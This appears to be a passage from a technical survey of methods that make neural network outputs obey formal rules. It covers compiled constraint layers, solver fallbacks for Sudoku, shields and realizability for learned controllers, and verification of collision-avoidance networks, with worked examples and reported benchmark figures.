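The last two rules don't mention x₅, and they hold exactly when some value of x₅ is allowed. Suppose the network outputs (1, 0, 6, 5, 4). Then x₅ would have to be at least 6 and at most 5, which is impossible, and the rule "x₁ ≤ x₂ or x₃ ≤ x₄" is violated because both parts are false. The layer therefore raises x₄ to 6, then raises x₅ to 6, and returns (1, 0, 6, 6, 6).

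If the original rules contradict each other, eliminating every variable leaves a false statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The compiler then reports before deployment that no allowed output exists.

The same elimination can show which inputs force a system to abstain. In the original toy specification, rule A is equivalent to "x < 0.5 or y1 > y0" and rule B to "x > 0.5 or y0 > y1". Eliminating the scores y0 and y1 leaves "x < 0.5 or x > 0.5", which is false only at x = 0.5.

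Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that every corrected output satisfies the rules, and that each value moves as little as possible given the values before it. The output as a whole may still move further than necessary. Suppose the only rule is x₁ ≥ x₂ and the network outputs (0, 10). A layer that starts with x₁ returns (0, 0), and one that starts with x₂ returns (10, 10). Both move the output by a distance of 10, although the nearest allowed point, (5, 5), is about 7.1 away.

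### What compilation costs

Elimination can produce very many rules, because it combines every lower bound on a variable with every upper bound. If a variable has ten of each, the compiler replaces 20 rules with 100. If half of those limit the next variable from below and half from above, the next step produces 2,500 rules, and a third such step produces more than 1.5 million. Many of these rules may be redundant, but Stoian and Giunchiglia acknowledge that the number of rules can grow faster than any polynomial.

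Their own tests were far from this limit. They used networks that generate artificial rows of data, such as medical or loan records, with 12 to 18 rules for each of five datasets. The layer added 0.04 to 0.08 milliseconds per row on average. The obvious alternative, discarding rows that break a rule and generating new ones, took longer than the layer on four datasets. On the fifth, it produced nothing in 24 hours because every row broke a rule.

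Compilation suits systems that use a fixed set of rules many times. If the rules change often, or elimination produces too many of them, a solver that works on one input at a time may be better. *Casper* (2026) proposes another layer that guarantees compliance, with scalability as an explicit goal.

Because the compiled layer is part of the network, training can account for its corrections. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues report that training with the layer raised accuracy on ROAD-R from 0.288 to 0.303, or 1.5 points on the earlier scale. Correcting with MaxSAT after training raised accuracy much less.

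### Sudoku: accept the network's answer or call a solver

A system can also discard a bad output and have a solver produce a new one, instead of repairing it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for this design when the rules are explicit, checking an answer takes little computation and mistakes have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku, in which each row, column and 3 × 3 block of a 9 × 9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9. A program can check a completed grid by reading these 27 groups and comparing the grid with the given digits. Finding a solution may require a long search, and Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is NP-complete.

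The system runs the network and checks its answer. If the answer obeys every rule, the system returns it. Otherwise it calls a complete solver, which finds a solution whenever one exists. A fuller version feeds the broken rules back to the network and reruns it a limited number of times before resorting to the solver.

Kong and colleagues illustrate this with AKOrN, a neural network that solves 89.5% of Sudoku puzzles that have fewer given digits than most of its training puzzles. The system would accept these answers and send the other 10.5% of puzzles to the solver. A check takes less than a microsecond, while running a network typically takes about 10 milliseconds.

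Every grid the system returns is correct if the checker and the solver have no bugs. The network's accuracy affects only how often the system needs the solver. Another network, SATNet, solves 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of the puzzles with fewer digits. With SATNet, the system would send almost 97% of those puzzles to the solver.

### Does the solver make the network unnecessary?

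When a Sudoku is typed in as digits, the solver that supplies the answer after the network fails could supply it every time, without the network. Kong and colleagues describe accepting the network's answer as the fast path, but Tdoku, a solver they cite, takes about 2.7 microseconds per puzzle and about 42 for the hardest ones. Both times are less than a two-hundredth of the 10 milliseconds they allow for the network. To reach 89.5%, AKOrN also has to generate 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and vote among them.

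Let N be the network's running time, V the time for a check, S the solver's running time and p the share of answers that pass. Trying the network first saves time on average only if

N + V + (1 − p)S < S, which means N + V < pS.

With N at 10 milliseconds and p at 0.895, the solver would have to take more than about 11 milliseconds per puzzle.

Some problems do take solvers that long. Kong and colleagues mention delivery routes with 100 stops, where the vehicle must reach each stop within a set time window. Checking a route takes one pass through the stops, but finding a valid one can take a long search. One neural method produced invalid routes in 38.22% of cases. A newer method that repeatedly refines its routes reduced this to 0.03%, so a system using it would rarely need a slow solver.

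The solver also cannot process images, so if the Sudoku is a photograph, a network has to recognise the digits first. In NeurASP, another system that Kong and colleagues discuss, a network recognises the digits and a solver fills in the grid. As with the pedestrian detector, the guarantee then depends on the network's output. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may find that the puzzle has no solution, which would expose the error, or it may return a valid solution to the wrong puzzle.

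The strongest reason to keep the network is that most specifications, unlike a proper Sudoku, allow more than one answer, and only the network uses the input to choose among them. On ROAD-R, a solver alone could label every box "car, moving away, in the same lane" without breaking a rule, whatever the camera showed.

When the network's answer fails the check, a system like ROAD-R should not discard it, because most of the 41 labels may still be right. MaxSAT correction keeps as much of the answer as the rules and the penalties for changing labels allow. Some shields similarly replace a robot's unsafe action with the closest safe one.

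## Outputs that affect later steps: shields for controllers and robots

A controller's outputs change its later inputs, unlike the labels on a video frame, which don't affect what the camera records next. An output that obeys every rule now can therefore leave the system with no allowed output at the next step.

Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres from a wall and travels 3 metres per step. At each step, a network chooses a speed within 1 metre per step of the previous one, and the vehicle then advances at the new speed. The only rule is that the distance to the wall must stay above zero.

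| New speed | Distance left | Lowest speed at the next step | Distance left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three speeds obey the rule at this step, so a check of the current output alone would accept any of them. But after speed 4 or 3, even the hardest braking takes the vehicle into the wall at the next step. A solver would then return "unsatisfiable", and abstaining would not help, because the vehicle would keep moving. Only speed 2 leaves enough room to stop. The vehicle can slow to 1 and then to 0, stopping 2 metres from the wall.

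### The winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the system can go on obeying the rules forever. In the braking example, a state consists of the distance d and the current speed v. A program can find the region by working backwards:

1. Start with every state that obeys the rule now, which means d > 0.
2. Remove each state from which every available speed leads out of the set.
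3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

In states with speed 4, the vehicle must advance at least 3 metres at the next step, so the first round removes those with d ≤ 3. The step after that adds at least 2 metres, so the second round removes those with d ≤ 5. The third round raises the limit to 6. Later rounds remove no more of these states, because the vehicle can then stop.

In general, braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + ⋯ + 1 metres, which equals v(v − 1)/2. The winning region is therefore

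d > v(v − 1)/2.

The starting state, with d = 5 and v = 3, lies inside it because 5 > 3. A new speed v′ keeps the vehicle inside if the remaining distance d − v′ exceeds v′(v′ − 1)/2, which simplifies to

d > v′(v′ + 1)/2.

At 5 metres, speed 2 passes this test because 5 > 3, and speed 3 fails because 5 < 6. The test reduces safety over the whole future to a condition on a single output, which a system can check at run time like any other rule. From any state in the region, at least one speed passes, because the vehicle can slow down by 1 or, if it has already stopped, stay where it is.

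### Realizability

A real vehicle's surroundings also affect how it moves. Suppose the road may be wet, and the vehicle may slide one extra metre in any step in which it moves. Braking from speed 3 then covers up to 3 metres in the first step and 2 in the second, for a total of 5 metres, which is exactly the distance to the wall. The vehicle might not slide, but the starting state is no longer in the winning region, because the region includes only states from which the system can obey the rules whatever its surroundings do.

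Computer scientists model this as a game between the system and its environment, which stands for everything the system does not control. At each step the environment chooses the input x, and the system responds with an output y. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that obeys the rules against every possible sequence of inputs. In symbols, it can satisfy the rules under the alternating quantifiers

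∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ ∀x₃ ∃y₃ …

The consistency check for a single output covers only one ∀x ∃y quantifier pair. A specification made up of rules about what must never happen is realizable exactly when the system starts inside the winning region. The braking rule is realizable from the starting state on a dry road but not on a wet one.

### Shields

A shield checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces any that would break the specification, now or later. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for building shields automatically, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies it to machine learning.

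In reinforcement learning, a controller learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving rewards, so it can cause accidents during training as well as afterwards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review shielding as a way to guarantee safety in both phases.

The calculation of the winning region above did not use the network that chooses the speed. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) say this is why building a shield usually takes less computation than verifying the whole system. The construction uses a small model of the parts that matter for safety and treats the controller as a black box. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the controller and keep the same shield. To prove the braking rule for a particular network, a verifier would have to describe the network once for every step, because each output affects the next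 input.

### Rules about time and numbers

Engineers usually write rules for shields in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary true/false logic. For example, "always (if left, then next not left)" forbids a robot from turning left twice in a row. If the network outputs a second left turn, the shield can substitute a right turn.

Shields mostly enforce safety rules, in the technical sense of rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps, such as "never hit the wall." "Eventually reach the goal" is not a safety rule, because the robot might still arrive no matter how long it has wandered. A robot can obey every rule against collisions by never moving, so the network has to move it toward the goal.

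Ordinary LTL has only true/false variables. To use it for speeds and distances, engineers had to divide the numbers into ranges by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields for an extended logic whose basic statements can be comparisons such as "y ≤ x". Their running example has two rules that must hold at every step, where x and y are integers:

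- If x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at this step.

The specification is realizable because the system can output 10 every time. The table shows what the shield does when a network receives five inputs in turn.

| Step | x | Network's y | Condition on y | Final y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | y ≤ 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | y ≤ 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | None | 13 |
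| 4 | 5 | 16 | y > 9 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | y > 9 and y ≤ 10 | 10 |

At step 5, the previous input was below 10, so y must exceed 9. The current input is 10, so y can be at most 10. The network outputs 11, which breaks the second condition, so the shield replaces it with 10, the only integer that satisfies both.

### Turning infinitely many inputs into three cases

Tools that compute winning regions for ordinary LTL are well developed, but they need a finite number of inputs and outputs. Boolean abstraction makes numerical rules fit these tools by replacing each comparison with a true/false variable, then adding rules that record which combinations of values the system can achieve.

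The running example contains three comparisons: x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. Once the environment has chosen x, the system can choose y to make the other two true or false, but not in every combination. When x is 9, for instance, no integer is both above 9 and at most x. The inputs fall into three groups:

| Input | y > 9 and y ≤ x | y > 9 and y > x | y ≤ 9 and y ≤ x | y ≤ 9 and y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
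| x ≤ 8 | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| x = 9 | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| x ≥ 10 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

The system can choose from the same combinations for every input in a group, so the infinite game reduces to one in which the environment picks a group and the system picks one of that group's combinations. The new game is realizable exactly when the original is.

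The system also has to remember whether the previous input was below 10. If it was, y must now exceed 9. The hardest case is an input of 10 or more immediately after one below 10, which requires "y > 9 and y ≤ x". The table lists this combination as possible for x ≥ 10, so the system always has an allowed move.

The abstraction can take a long time to compute. Three comparisons have eight combinations of true and false values, and there are 2⁸ = 256 sets of combinations that an input might leave available. With ten comparisons, the number of such sets is 2¹⁰²⁴. Practical algorithms avoid listing every set, and they handle groups of comparisons separately when the groups share no variables. Even so, Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, needed about two and a half hours to prepare a controller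 for their largest benchmark, which has 19 variables and 36 comparisons. This preparation happens once, before deployment.

### What happens at each step

The finished controller has three parts:

1. The partitioner finds the group that the input belongs to.
2. The Boolean controller, which the synthesis tool produced, picks a combination of true and false values for the comparisons.
3. The provider finds a number that matches this combination.

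At step 5 of the example, the partitioner places x = 10 in the third group. The Boolean controller has stored that the previous input was below 10 and picks "y > 9 and y ≤ x". The provider substitutes 10 for x and uses an SMT solver to find an integer y such that y > 9 and y ≤ 10. The solver returns y = 10.

The solver can never return "unsatisfiable" here, because the abstraction lists only combinations that some number achieves. It only has to produce a value.

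### Permissive and intrusive shields

A synthesis tool can return either the whole winning region or a single strategy that stays inside it. Rodríguez and colleagues show how to build a shield from each. A shield built from the whole region is permissive, because it accepts every combination that the region allows. A shield built from one strategy is more intrusive, because it accepts the network's output only if the output matches the combination that the strategy picked.

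At step 1, for example, the input is 15 and the network proposes 6. The only condition is y ≤ 15, so a permissive shield keeps the 6. Suppose the Boolean controller always picks "y > 9 and y ≤ x" when x is at least 10. An intrusive shield would then replace 6 with some number from 10 to 15, even though 6 satisfies the condition.

An intrusive shield would make a network with true/false outputs pointless, because the strategy would determine every output. A network with numeric outputs would keep some freedom, since the strategy's choice might allow any value from 10 to 15.

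Shortcuts in the abstraction can also make a shield more intrusive. An input of 9 leaves the system fewer options than an input of 8 or less, so an opponent trying to make the system fail would never choose the smaller input. A tool can therefore drop the first row of the table when deciding realizability and treat inputs of 8 or less like 9. The resulting shield is still safe. But if x is 0 and the network proposes 2, the output matches "y ≤ 9 and y > x", which the shortened table lists as impossible. The shield then replaces 2 with another number, such as −1, even if no rule restricts y at that step.

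The practical reason to use an intrusive shield is that a single strategy is usually faster to compute than the whole winning region. Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that engineers may want one for especially critical tasks, but both kinds of shield guarantee the same rules, so the extra replacements do not make the system more compliant.

### Choosing the closest safe value

When several numbers satisfy the specification, an ordinary solver may return any of them. Suppose the previous input was below 10, the current one is 12 and the network proposes 15. The values 10, 11 and 12 are all acceptable, and 12 is the closest to 15.

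Rodríguez and colleagues get the closest value by adding a soft constraint, which plays the same role as an optional clause in MaxSAT. It requires the new value y′ to be at least as close to the network's y as any other acceptable value z:

for every acceptable z, |y′ − y| ≤ |z − y|.

Engineers can add other preferences, such as keeping y low, and weight them in case they conflict. With a permissive shield, the search can also compare combinations and return the closest value that any of them allows.

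The closest safe value is often at the edge of the permitted range. If a network repeatedly outputs too high a speed, a shield of this kind lets the vehicle travel at the highest speed the winning region allows at every step, which leaves little margin for errors in the region itself.

### How long a shield takes to respond

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with an earlier method from 2019, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, which handles only linear arithmetic on real numbers. They used the same 13 specifications that Wu and colleagues had used. Producing the final number took 0.157 milliseconds on average, against 0.557 for the earlier method. The step before it, which works on true/false values, took less than half as long as its counterpart. (Their text puts this step at 0.21 microseconds, while the units in their table imply about 2.1. Either figure is tiny next to the time for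 the final number.)

Asking for the closest safe value raised the average running time to only about 0.171 milliseconds. The comparison measured only running time, not how often the shields would intervene on a real controller or whether a robot would still do its job well.

An average of less than a millisecond is fast enough for most robots, but Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez give three reasons not to call a solver while a system is running. The solver may not finish, especially on a small embedded computer. It may return different values for the same formula. It is also slower than ordinary code.

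They tested the second problem by repeating a sequence of five inputs 100 times. The rules allowed more than one value at 400 of the 500 steps. The solver returned 2 at 380 of these steps and some other value at the remaining 20. Every output was safe, but this variation makes faults harder to reproduce.

Like the compiled layers in PiShield, their remedy does the reasoning before deployment, and a stored function replaces the solver call. For the combination "y > 9 and y ≤ x" with x ≥ 10, the function "return 10" always works. "Return x" gives the largest acceptable value. To stay as close as possible to the network's proposal p, the function can return

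min(max(p, 10), x),

which raises p to 10 if it is too low and lowers it to x if it is too high. Logicians call these Skolem functions, and a tool can generate them automatically for some kinds of arithmetic, including linear arithmetic.

In the first experiment, the stored functions took 2.9 microseconds on average, compared with 169 for the solver. They were also roughly 50 to 60 times faster on the other benchmarks. But with either method, the partitioner in this prototype took 28 milliseconds to find the right group, so replacing the solver cut the total time by less than 1%. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez say that the partitioner would be easy to speed up. This is plausible for small specifications. In the example with three groups, two comparisons are enough to find the right one.

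### A shield for a navigating robot

In the numerical example, the system carries only one true/false fact from each step to the next, namely whether x was below 10. The braking vehicle carries a number, its distance from the wall, and each new distance depends on the previous one.

Rules that relate numbers across steps make realizability undecidable in general, as Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez point out. No program can give the right answer for every such specification, even if the rules use only addition on integers. An unbounded number carried from step to step can serve as a computer's memory, so a specification can describe any program, and no method can tell for every program whether it ever stops. The braking example has a simple answer only because its dynamics are simple.

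A robot shield must handle this problem because a robot's position always depends on its previous position. Kim and colleagues restrict their specifications to a part of LTL modulo theories that they call the anticipation fragment, for which realizability is decidable. Their shield also has memory, so it can enforce rules about past behaviour, such as not driving in loops.

Because the offline check has proved realizability, the shield always has a safe action as long as the model is right. At run time, the shield leaves safe actions unchanged. When an action is unsafe, an optimizer looks for a safe one that differs from it as little as possible. If the optimizer does not finish within its time limit, a fallback solver takes over. Because the actions are continuous, the shield can make a small adjustment to the robot's motion instead of choosing from a short list of manoeuvres.

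Without the shield, the trained robot reached its goal in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. That collision rate is good for a learned controller but would be unacceptable for most real vehicles. Kim and colleagues report that the shield ensured safety without reducing the success rate. However, they do not give solver times, and they list real-time use as unsolved. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the shield improves safety than that it could run quickly enough for a fast robot.

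Realizability guarantees that a safe action exists, but not that a solver will find it in time. A fallback solver can be late too. In the braking example, slowing down by 1 is safe in every state of the winning region, so a better fallback is to brake whenever the solver has not answered. For more complicated robots, engineers could store a function that always supplies a safe action and use the optimizer only to look for one closer to the network's proposal. If the optimizer were late, the robot would still move safely, though less efficiently.

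### Explaining why a specification is unrealizable

When the realizability check fails, engineers need to know which rules to change. A tool can compute a strategy that lets the environment force a violation, but such strategies are often too large for a person to understand. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest sequence of inputs that leaves the system with no allowed output.

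Their first example differs by a single symbol from a realizable specification. Again, x and y are integers:

- If x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x at this step.

If the second rule said "y ≤ x", the system could output 2 every time. With "y < x", the environment can choose x = 1 and then x = 2. The second output must then be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no integer is. (If y could be any real number, the system could always output 1.5.)

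To find this sequence, the method writes out copies of the rules for a fixed number of steps and asks a solver whether some inputs break them whatever the system does. For one step, the formula has the form

∃x₁ ∀y₁ (the rules fail).

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", because the system can always pick a small enough y₁. For two steps, the formula becomes

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ (the rules fail),

and the solver finds x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. As in formal verification, "satisfiable" is the bad result.

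Some specifications have no such fixed sequence, because the environment has to react to what the system does. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues illustrate this with an example that includes these rules:

- If 5 ≤ x < 10 and y < 0, then y > 9 at the next step.
- If 5 ≤ x < 10 and y ≥ 0, then y ≤ 9 at the next step.
- If 10 ≤ x ≤ 15, then y < x at this step.
- If x > 15, then y > x at this step.

Suppose the environment starts with x = 7. If the system answers with a negative number, its next output must exceed 9. The environment then chooses 10, which requires that output to be below 10. If the system answers with zero or a positive number, its next output can be at most 9, and the environment chooses 18, which requires an output above 18. In both cases, the system has no valid second output. Neither 10 nor 18 would work against both answers. For example, if the environment had committed to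 10 in advance, the system could have answered 7 with a positive number and then given any output up to 9.

To find explanations of this kind, the solver has to alternate between the two players:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ (the rules fail).

Unlike the version with a fixed sequence, this version finds an explanation for every unrealizable safety specification if it searches enough steps ahead, but it is much slower. On a set of industrial benchmarks, the faster of two methods searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. With alternation, searching ten steps took from about six minutes to an hour and a half, and many searches of 20 steps did not finish.

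Long sequences matter because requirements can refer to very different lengths of time. If one requirement refers to 0.2 seconds and another to 20 seconds, a model with 0.2-second steps needs 100 steps to cover both.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues also apply their method to a simulated drone that flies around four circular danger zones in the wind. The drone must not be inside a zone for more than one of any five consecutive steps. Their search found explanations of both kinds. In one, the wind pushes the drone into a zone whatever the drone does. In the other, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger gust from another direction then causes a collision.

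In the simulation's default settings, the drone can move itself at most 0.5 units per step along each axis, while the wind can move it by up to 0.6, so the drone cannot hold its position against the strongest wind even at full power.

The two explanations require different changes. If real winds are never that strong, the engineers can lower the limit in the model. If real winds do not reverse direction from one step to the next, the engineers can add a rule that limits how fast the wind changes. Either change weakens the environment and may make the specification realizable. If the strong winds are real, however, the engineers need a more powerful drone or a route further from the danger zones, because lowering the limit would make the proof succeed without making the drone any safer.

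### When the model of the dynamics is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on a model of how actions change the state, so the guarantee can fail if the model predicts wrongly. The self-correcting layer for ACAS Xu needs no such model, because its rules concern only the current input and output.

Suppose an engineer computed the winning region of the braking vehicle for a dry road, but the road is wet. The vehicle starts 5 metres from the wall at speed 3, and the shield approves speed 2. The vehicle slides an extra metre and ends up 2 metres from the wall instead of 3. This state is still inside the computed region, so the shield approves speed 1. The vehicle slides again, advances 2 metres and hits the wall, even though both approvals were correct under the dry-road model.

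Engineers can guard against this by including the slide in the model, but the vehicle must then start braking earlier, and the shield will overrule the network more often when the road is dry. An overly cautious model can make the specification unrealizable. For example, if the model allowed the vehicle to slide even after it had stopped, no distance from the wall would be safe, and the winning region would be empty.

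The model also divides time into steps. In the drone simulation, wind and motor together can move the drone by 1.1 units per step along each axis, so the drone can cut across the edge of a danger zone even if it starts and ends the step outside the zone. A rule that tests positions only at the end of each step would miss this, so the zones in the model have to be somewhat larger than the real ones.

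The robot's surroundings can also change. Corsi and colleagues note that existing methods typically produce a static shield for one specification. If an obstacle appears that was not in the specification, the old winning region may include states from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

If an error in the model takes the system outside the true winning region, no shield can guarantee recovery, because the environment can by definition force a violation from there. The system then needs a separate fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

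## Using verification and run-time checks together

A shield normally checks every action, even in states where the network never makes a mistake. A verifier can find many of those states before deployment, so the shield can stay off in them. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods in this way.

In the simpler test task, Particle World, an agent crosses a flat arena to reach a target. Its network receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions, the agent's position and the target's position. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and one output per direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, by 0.055 times that output. For example, if the highest output is 0.8 for "up", the agent moves up 0.044 units. The rule forbids any step longer than the distance to the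 obstacle in that direction, so it would forbid this step if the obstacle were 0.03 units away. Unlike the braking vehicle, the agent has no momentum, so a rule about single steps is enough.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs at which each one breaks the rule. In a separate measurement without a shield, their collision rates were 0.2% to 0.6%. A shield eliminated the collisions but made the system 31 to 40 times slower, even though it replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions.

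### Dividing the inputs into safe and unsafe regions

The toy network f(x) = (0.6, x) can illustrate the division. Under the repaired rules, it fails for inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 and complies everywhere else. The method has five steps:

1. **Split.** A program called ε-ProVe tests random inputs from a region. If it finds no violation, it provisionally marks the region as safe. Otherwise it either splits the region and tests the parts, or marks the whole region as unsafe.
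2. **Prove.** Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, searches each provisionally safe region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the region becomes unsafe.
3. **Merge.** A clustering algorithm joins unsafe regions into larger ones.
4. **Simplify.** The solver Z3 shortens the formula that describes these regions. For example, "0.5 ≤ x < 0.55 or 0.55 ≤ x < 0.6" becomes "0.5 ≤ x < 0.6".
5. **Run.** At each step, the system checks whether the input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does.

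Step 2 is necessary because sampling can miss violations. Repeatedly halving the toy network's input range produces a region from about 0.594 to 0.625, and the network fails on the lowest fifth of it. Five random samples from this region would all miss that fifth about a third of the time, but Marabou would find a counterexample such as 0.595.

Step 3 merges unsafe regions to keep the stored description small. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions per agent on average, and comparing every input with all of them would use up much of the time saved. A merged region may include some safe inputs, for which the shield runs unnecessarily, but merging never leaves out an unsafe input.

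Splitting took four to eight minutes per agent. The proofs took two hours on average on a cluster with 160 processors, although each network has only 32 ReLUs. Unlike verifying a single ACAS Xu property, the task requires many separate proofs that together cover the safe part of the whole input space.

The guarantee has a gap because Corsi and colleagues typically counted a forbidden move as a violation only if it won by a given margin. A region can therefore pass, and have the shield turned off, even if a forbidden move narrowly wins somewhere inside it.

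### How much time the division saves

The second task, Mapless Navigation, uses a simulated robot with seven distance sensors. The table gives the range over five controllers for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with the shield always on | 31–40 times the network alone | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Share of steps in unsafe regions | 29–45% | 1.3–62% |
| Running time with the shield on only there | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
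| Time saved | 41–65% | 20–71% |

The guarantee is weaker for Mapless Navigation. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for this task to save time, so they labelled regions "safe" based on sampling alone. The robot's sensors also point 30 degrees apart, so neither the network nor the shield can detect an obstacle between two of them.

Looking up the region also takes time. One robot controller needed the shield at only 1.3% of steps, which should have added about 5% to its running time. The actual increase was 60%, and the lookup probably accounts for most of the difference. The timings leave out step 4 because the simplified formula was slightly slower to use than the list of regions.

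The savings also depend on how slow the shield is. Corsi and colleagues gave it 1,000 formulas per task, and it tests and corrects each action. But a program can test the Particle World rule with one multiplication and one comparison. A system could run this test at every step and call a solver only when an action fails, which would happen at 5% to 11% of steps. The solver would then run less often than the shield does under the division, and the test would also catch forbidden moves that the network selects by a narrow margin. The division is more useful where testing an action is slow.

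### One formula for a monitor and a proof

A proof about single outputs doesn't rule out a later crash if the vehicle has momentum. Some verifiers therefore analyse the network and the vehicle together, but only over a limited period, usually seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by starting from a control envelope, which specifies the actions allowed in each state and leaves the choice among them to the controller.

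Engineers first prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, which describes programs together with the continuous motion they control. This proof covers the motion between decisions as well as the positions at each decision. The proof does not involve the network, so engineers can often reuse an envelope from earlier research.

The braking vehicle already has a simple envelope for whole-number speeds. At distance d and speed v, a new speed v′ is allowed if

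|v′ − v| ≤ 1 and d > v′(v′ + 1)/2.

The condition that defines the winning region, d > v(v − 1)/2, is an invariant, meaning that it stays true after every allowed action. At run time, a monitor evaluates the envelope formula for each speed the network proposes. During verification, a solver looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output violates the envelope.

If the network always keeps the current speed, so v′ = v, the query is satisfiable. One solution is d = 5 and v = 3, because speed 3 requires more than 6 metres. If the network always brakes, so v′ = max(v − 1, 0), the query is unsatisfiable, because for any moving vehicle the envelope then requires d > (v − 1)v/2, which is the invariant.

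Limiting the search to the invariant excludes violations that can't occur when the vehicle starts inside the winning region. For example, even the braking network violates the envelope at d = 1 and v = 3, but a vehicle that starts inside the winning region never reaches that state.

### Why the proof covers unlimited time

The argument is an induction over the controller's decisions:

1. The vehicle starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
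2. Whenever the invariant holds, the network chooses an action inside the envelope, because the query is unsatisfiable.
3. After any action inside the envelope, the vehicle has not crashed and the invariant holds again, by the proof in differential dynamic logic.

Steps 2 and 3 apply again at every later decision. The solver only has to check one decision, so the query contains one copy of the network however long the journey lasts.

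Realistic envelopes often contain curves, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. For example, a car that approaches another at relative speed v and can brake at a rate B needs a gap of at least v²/(2B), which is not linear in v. Teuber and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight lines and gives the linear version to an ordinary verifier. If that version has no counterexample, neither does the original.

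A counterexample to the linear version might be a false alarm, so Mosaic finds the region around it in which every ReLU stays either active or inactive. The network is a linear function there, so an SMT solver can check the original curved condition with only the network's inputs as unknowns. This makes the method complete, meaning it reports a violation exactly when one exists.

### Collision avoidance, cruise control and a Zeppelin

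The main case study concerns networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. Each vertical network has 270 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe, and checked eight networks for encounters with an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
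|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0.28 | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 4.45 | 7,846 |

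In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

The two positive results exclude clear-of-conflict advisories, so they do not show that the networks warn the pilot whenever a warning is necessary. In a partial search of encounters with climbing or descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for these two networks too.

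For the six networks that failed, the search listed every region with a violation. Engineers can use these regions to retrain the networks, or switch to a fallback controller inside them. They could also check each advisory against the envelope formula at run time and replace only those that violate it.

Teuber and colleagues also checked controllers for adaptive cruise control, taking between 47 and 300 seconds for each. In a third study, they trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because of winds that rarely occur.

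### SMLE: a network that is easy to verify

The networks in these case studies were already trained when the verifier received them. Francobaldi and Lombardi instead give the network a structure that makes verification easy. They treat it as a large part that computes a list of internal values z and a final layer that computes the outputs from z by linear equations. Two small additional models compute a lower and an upper limit for each value in z, and the network moves any value outside its limits to the nearer limit.

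The verifier can now ignore the large part. It checks whether any z within the limits could make the final layer break a rule. For linear rules and linear limits, this takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is.

Suppose the final layer computes y = 2z from a single internal value z, which is limited to between 0.2 and 0.5, and the rule is y ≤ 0.9. At z = 0.5 the output is 1.0, so the check fails. Training then makes the smallest change to the final layer's constants that removes this counterexample, which gives y = 1.96z − 0.08. The highest possible output is now 0.9.

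If the large part never produced a value above 0.4, the original layer would already have been safe and the change would have been unnecessary. The check can raise false alarms of this kind, and the corrections can reduce accuracy. During training, the method makes one correction after every ordinary update. At the end, it repeats the corrections until it finds no more counterexamples. The guarantee applies only if this final stage succeeds, which it did for every model tested.

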